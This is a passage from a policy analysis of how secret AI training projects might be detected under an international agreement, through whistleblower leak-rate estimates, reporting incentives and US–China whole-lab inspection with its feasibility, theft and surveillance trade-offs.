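The last row drops the assumption that team members act independently, since colleagues who chose the same employer for the same reasons may well all stay silent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the whole team believes in the project and nobody would report it, and a 20% chance that the team has doubts and each member has a 10% chance of reporting. Each member's average chance of reporting is still 2%, but the chance that anyone reports falls from 64% to 20%.

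A careful organiser would also keep the team small. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a mathematical model of whistleblowing in Britain's health service, predicts that conspirators recruit only as many people as they need, because each extra member increases the risk of exposure. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a secret project to build a leading model from scratch would have been hard to limit to ten people. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far fewer people, and AI agents may also replace many of those who would once have known about a secret project.

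The assumed 2% could be much too high. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, applied a similar calculation to three secrets that came out, including the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme and flawed forensic work at the FBI. He estimated the chance of a leak at about 0.0004% to 0.025% per person per year. Even at the top of that range, a secret known to 50 people would have only about a 1.2% chance of leaking within a year.

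Grimes deliberately kept his leak rates low by assuming that far too many people knew each secret, such as all 30,000 NSA staff. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff. If only its 28 hair analysts had known, his method would give a leak rate of about 0.4% per person per year, and a group of 50 would have roughly a 20% chance of a leak each year. But he could only study secrets that somebody had exposed, which makes leaks look more common than they are.

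Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that 57–67% of the whistleblowers in their sample suffered retaliation. They took the cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers, so the sample can't show how many people stayed silent out of fear. It does suggest that a report may come too late. Where the wrongdoing was continuing and its end date was known, it had typically lasted about three years, whereas a laboratory can finish a training run in a few months.

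Someone also has to act on the report. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic failures, had written hundreds of letters to his superiors, who ignored him. If inspectors followed up only half of all reports, the 64% in the starting case would fall to about 39%.

Good rules could improve these odds. An employee may know about a project without knowing that the company left it out of its declaration, so Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff see some of the company's claims in confidence. They also suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person. If inspectors met everyone, a meeting would not mark anyone out as an informer. According to the health service model, amnesty for conspirators would also help, because it would give them a reason to report. The draft treaty comes close to offering amnesty by banning retaliatory prosecution.

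The proposals disagree about whether to pay whistleblowers. Scher recommends strong incentives and cites the American financial regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The draft treaty leaves payments out, partly because they might look like paying citizens to betray their own countries. Beri and Baker found that money played some part in 27% of their cases, while at least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have moral reasons. Protection may therefore matter more than payment, but rewards were rarely available in these cases, so the sample may leave out people who would have reported for money.

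### Is whole-lab inspection feasible now?

Under whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would place inspectors in each other's leading AI laboratories. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question staff, and read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but they could not change anything. Supporters say most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log experiments, so a company would mainly have to give inspectors accounts on existing systems. Inspectors would concentrate on the jobs that used the most compute and have AI agents search the rest.

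An inspector who could search every message and job log would have wider access than any published agreement gives an outside assessor, and would have a reasonable chance of finding an undisclosed project.

Supporters claim that governments could start inspections without new technology, which is probably right for laboratories they already know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection "currently deployable", though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as feasible within a year and argue that physical access can often replace technical tools that are not ready.

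Supporters of whole-lab inspection say that a large training run would be hard to hide from someone who could read all the logs, which is true only if the logs are complete. Their case is much weaker if inspectors must also rule out deception, which Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible. Nobody has tried whole-lab inspection at a leading AI company, so its error rate is unknown.

A government could also move its most sensitive work to a classified site. Critics expect national security officials to resist giving up a military advantage, and inspectors can't visit a site they don't know exists. Supporters reply that chip makers' sales records would show how many chips were missing, and that refusing to reveal a site's purpose would justify pressure on the government. Counting missing chips requires nearly complete records, but many chips already in use are untraced. Baker and colleagues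 also warn that inspectors would struggle to detect well-hidden data centres, or training spread across many small ones.

For known sites, the draft treaty proposes a compromise in which sensitive facilities would have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. It acknowledges that unequal rules might seem unfair. Such rules would also give a government a good reason to call a site sensitive if it wanted to hide a project there.

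Companies would worry most about theft. Supporters of whole-lab inspection reply that inspectors would change little, because governments can already steal AI laboratories' secrets by hacking them or recruiting staff. This is their least convincing reply, since a spy may get only part of the code and risks being caught, whereas an inspector could lawfully read all of it every day. Scher's automated review would expose much less, because inspectors would see only the suspicious passages, but they would depend more on software that the company might try to fool. A sensible compromise would be to start with automated searches and let inspectors read the originals when a search finds something.

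If a country refused to admit inspectors, supporters would respond with export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. They think both governments would normally prefer to cooperate, since an AI disaster in either country could harm the other. The draft treaty goes further and allows military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort if there is credible evidence of a serious violation. A refusal is a good reason for suspicion but, like the gaps in Iraq's records, it isn't proof. Sabotage could start the kind of conflict that whole-lab inspection is supposed to prevent.

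Surveillance of staff is a problem even if every government cooperates. Employees who accept monitoring by their employer have not agreed to let a foreign government read their messages, though supporters point out that the companies already collect most of the data. Employees with relatives in the inspecting country might be especially easy to pressure. Constant monitoring could also discourage whistleblowers, since the company might see who had contacted an inspector, so inspectors would need a separate channel that the company could not watch. Scher suggests analysing the data automatically to protect privacy, but he also lists workplaces without personal devices as a way to stop researchers evading the monitoring.

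Scher warns that governments could use his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programmes fairly safe from such abuse but thinks other methods would need extremely careful safeguards. The draft treaty creates a particular risk because its technical body could change the definition of banned research. A government with influence over that body might use it against a foreign competitor or an unpopular group of scientists.

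Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the treaty, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. In their view, a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They propose shared control between countries, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards.

Their comparison will persuade only readers who think that, without a treaty, superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. It offers much less support for giving a national regulator the same powers over ordinary research. A regulator looking for one undisclosed training run could manage with narrower powers. For example, a search could require a warrant that names the suspected breach, have a time limit, and be open to challenge by the laboratory in court.
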